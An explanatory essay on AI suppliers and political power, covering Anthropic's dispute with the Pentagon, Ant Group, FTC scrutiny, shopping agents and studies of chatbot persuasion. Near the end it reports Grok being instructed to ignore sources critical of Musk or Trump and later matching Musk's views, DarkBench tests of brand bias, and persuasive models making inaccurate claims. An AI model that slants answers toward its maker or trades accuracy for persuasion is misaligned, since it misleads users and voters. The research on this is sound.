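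The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took the opposite view of the designation under the second law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, giving more weight to the military's choice of AI during an active conflict than to one company's finances. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding that weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's job. The dissenting judge disagreed that Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

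The rulings also differ on why the government acted. The California judge said the government was retaliating for criticism, whereas Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), published on the day of the appeals ruling, attributes the designation to the contract terms that Anthropic rejected. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's wording indicated a different kind of threat.

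On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again. The California judge herself accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes.

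### Why the Pentagon could leave

By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish version of a BBC report, says the military had used Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven and had to switch to other models. The switch missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the same reporting.

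Officials say the change did no harm. Michael told reporters that soldiers liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Musk's Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The technology chief of Palantir, the contractor that runs Maven, likewise describes no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The replacement is not in doubt, but both men had reasons to play down any problems, and neither offered measurements.

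Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whichever company made it. The department now wants several suppliers, so each will have less leverage than Anthropic, which did not have enough.

A rough way to compare the two cases is to ask how much a customer would give up to avoid losing a service:

most the supplier can demand = monthly loss without the service × months without it

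Suppose losing a service costs an army the equivalent of $100 million a month. If a replacement takes three years, avoiding the loss is worth up to $3.6 billion. If it takes seven months, the figure is $700 million. If the old supplier also has to keep providing the service for six of those months, the figure falls to $100 million. The Pentagon kept Claude until nearly all of its replacements were in place, so it had very little to lose by refusing Anthropic's terms.

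Anthropic also cannot alter its model after delivery, shut it down or see what officials ask it, because the model runs on the government's or a contractor's systems. Its two restrictions existed only in a contract. SpaceX, by contrast, runs its own satellites and can end coverage in a chosen area within minutes. For a government worried about dependence, where an AI model runs may therefore matter as much as who made it.

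Anthropic had some advantages too. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, other agencies were preparing to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding security flaws. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California named the National Security Agency and NASA among those already deploying it. A supplier with a valuable lead remains attractive even to a government that has called it a risk. The dispute didn't ruin the company either. It raised a record sum from investors in November, while the designation upheld in Washington was still in force.

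Both outcomes depended on the law as well as on whether substitutes were available. SpaceX needs American launch licences and earns a great deal from American government contracts, so it could refuse Ukraine more easily than it could refuse Washington. Anthropic could sue, and it won court protection for its other business, but no court could bring back a customer that had switched to another supplier.

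### States that overruled rich companies

China's government overruled one of the country's most valuable companies in a few days. Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users. It also arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. Ant planned to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. The sale would have been the largest ever at the time, raising at least $34 billion and valuing the company at over $300 billion.

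On 24 October, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of having a pawnshop mentality and regulators of holding back innovation. Officials summoned him on 2 November and published draft rules that would make online lenders supply at least 30% of the money in loans made jointly with banks. Ant had been supplying about 2%. On 3 November, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing.

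The new rules addressed a real problem, because Ant arranged the loans and collected fees while banks bore most of the losses if borrowers didn't repay. But the timing suggests that officials also wanted to discipline Ma, who then disappeared from public view for nearly three months. By 2023 he had given up control of Ant, and a share buyback that year valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its value before the listing. The state could change Ant's owners and rules without shutting down Alipay, which hundreds of millions of people depended on.

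This is strong evidence that wealth doesn't automatically become political control, even for a company that handles much of a country's payments. It is weaker evidence about democracies, where a company can sue, fund candidates and complain to the press.

American regulators have begun to use powers that require more procedure. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic had told investors the investigation could force changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena forces a company to reveal information that an agency needs to prove it broke the law, though it does not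 by itself overrule the company's decisions.

The White House has relied more on voluntary agreements. On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

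Voluntary commitments have the same weakness as OpenAI's abandoned profit cap, since a company can reconsider when keeping its word becomes expensive. After the Anthropic dispute, they may also be less than fully voluntary. A company that has watched the government try to cut a competitor off from every military contractor may hesitate to refuse to sign a commitment, whatever its terms.

### When the state becomes the danger

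A government that can always replace its AI suppliers is safe from being ruled by them, but it may still threaten its own citizens. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a warning shot for future concentrations of power. Their examples of such concentrations include a government that combines AI with its existing security forces to repress its people.

Anthropic refused the two uses most relevant to that danger, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Surveillance could help a government find opponents early, and autonomous weapons could reduce its need for soldiers who might disobey. The Pentagon didn't ask for permission to break the law, and nothing in the case shows that it planned either use. But the law may allow a lot of surveillance that was impractical when people had to read the records themselves.

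Competition among suppliers reduces each supplier's leverage, and in doing so it can also remove a check on the state. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If five companies can do a job and four refuse, the government can still use the fifth. A rule that binds the government works however many suppliers there are, so Congress is better placed than any company to prohibit a use.

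Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, but being shut out of a whole industry is much worse than declining a contract, and that prospect could make even a principled supplier give in.

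Even so, company executives are not a good substitute for democratic control. Voters did not choose Musk or Amodei. When Musk refused a military request in Ukraine, he was weighing the risk of a wider war. In the United States, Anthropic was weighing civil liberties and the reliability of its own product. Future refusals could have other motives, and a company could use the same kind of leverage to seek lower taxes.

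### Assistants between people and what they buy or read

Citizens can also depend on AI suppliers, though less dramatically. Someone who asks an AI agent to order a kettle or summarise the news sees only what the agent selects. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly campaign group, warns that AI agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies.

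Search engines offer a precedent. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service at the top of search results and demoting competitors. The commission found that after some of these demotions, traffic to certain competing sites fell by 85% in Britain and by up to 92% in Germany. The EU's highest court didn't uphold the fine until 2024, and a company that depends on a dominant service to reach customers may not survive a seven-year wait.

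An AI answer can divert more traffic from a site than a low ranking can, because the user may not need to visit any other site. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits. The summary may not have caused the whole difference, since people may look for summaries on questions that need less reading anyway. But news organisations that depend on visits still have reason to worry.

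Shopping agents go further and choose for the user. In the 2025 paper *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Amine Allouah and colleagues had AI models shop in a simulated online store and varied the order, prices and labels of the products. A product's position on the page affected how often a model bought it, and different models favoured different products from the same list. If most shoppers used one model, its quirks could determine which sellers survived, even if nobody intended it.

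Existing gatekeepers can resist new AI assistants. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity to stop that company's AI agent from shopping on Amazon's site for users. Such disputes could leave customers with more choice, or with one company that owns both the shop and the assistant.

For now, an unhappy user can open another company's assistant in a minute, which is far easier than replacing Starlink. Switching will become harder if an assistant holds years of a person's messages, preferences and payment details. Users also have to notice a problem before they switch, and a slightly biased selection is hard to detect.

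### How far chatbots move political opinions

Researchers have tested on a large scale whether a biased assistant could change political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the participants' answers with those of a control group.

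Conversations with leading models moved opinions by roughly 8 to 11 points and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the average shift reached about 16 points, and 26 points among people who initially disagreed. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The models became persuasive mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate. El and Zou's experiments with simulated voters found a similar trade-off between persuasion and truth.

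*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, a 2025 paper by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested chatbot persuasion before real elections. Two months before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5. The larger shift was about four times the effect earlier studies had measured for video advertisements. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

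These are large effects for political persuasion, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers paid people to take part, and few voters would choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a chatbot that supports the other side. The experiments also measured changes on a rating scale rather than votes. And participants didn't hear a reply from the opposing campaign's chatbot, as they might in a real election.

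The company behind a popular AI assistant could influence voters more than a campaign with a much more persuasive chatbot, because the assistant reaches more people. If a campaign's chatbot moved its users by 10 points, but only 5% of voters used it and 40% of the effect lasted until election day, the average voter would move by 0.2 points. If an ordinary assistant used by 60% of voters moved them by just one point, and daily use made the effect last, the average voter would move by 0.6 points.

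Hackenburg and colleagues also found that special training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger one from OpenAI. Many groups will be able to build persuasive chatbots, so a few companies are unlikely to monopolise the technique, though they are much more likely to monopolise the audience.

### Whether assistants favour their makers

The persuasion experiments show what models can do when told to persuade, but not whether companies use them this way. There is some direct evidence that assistants favour the companies that build them. For *DarkBench*, published in 2025, Esben Kran and colleagues wrote 660 prompts to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral for manipulative behaviour. One group of prompts tested for brand bias, such as ranking the developer's own chatbot above its competitors. Some models favoured their developers' products,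 while others showed little sign of it.

Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, provides the clearest examples involving an owner's opinions. In February 2025, users found that its hidden instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval, and reversed the change. In July, users noticed that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the war in Gaza. xAI said that the model, having no opinions of its own, had tried to match what xAI or Musk might think, and the company changed the instructions again.

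If the July explanation is accurate, it is more troubling than the first, because nobody had to order the bias. Information about who made a model may be enough to make it favour its maker's views. But users discovered both problems within days, and xAI had to respond in public.

This evidence covers product rankings and one unusually prominent owner. It doesn't establish that assistants bias their answers about AI regulation, which would matter most for turning economic dominance into political control. Researchers could test this by asking several companies' models the same questions about a bill that would hurt one company and help another. The test would work less well once assistants adapt their answers to each user's history, because outside researchers would no longer see the answers ordinary voters get.
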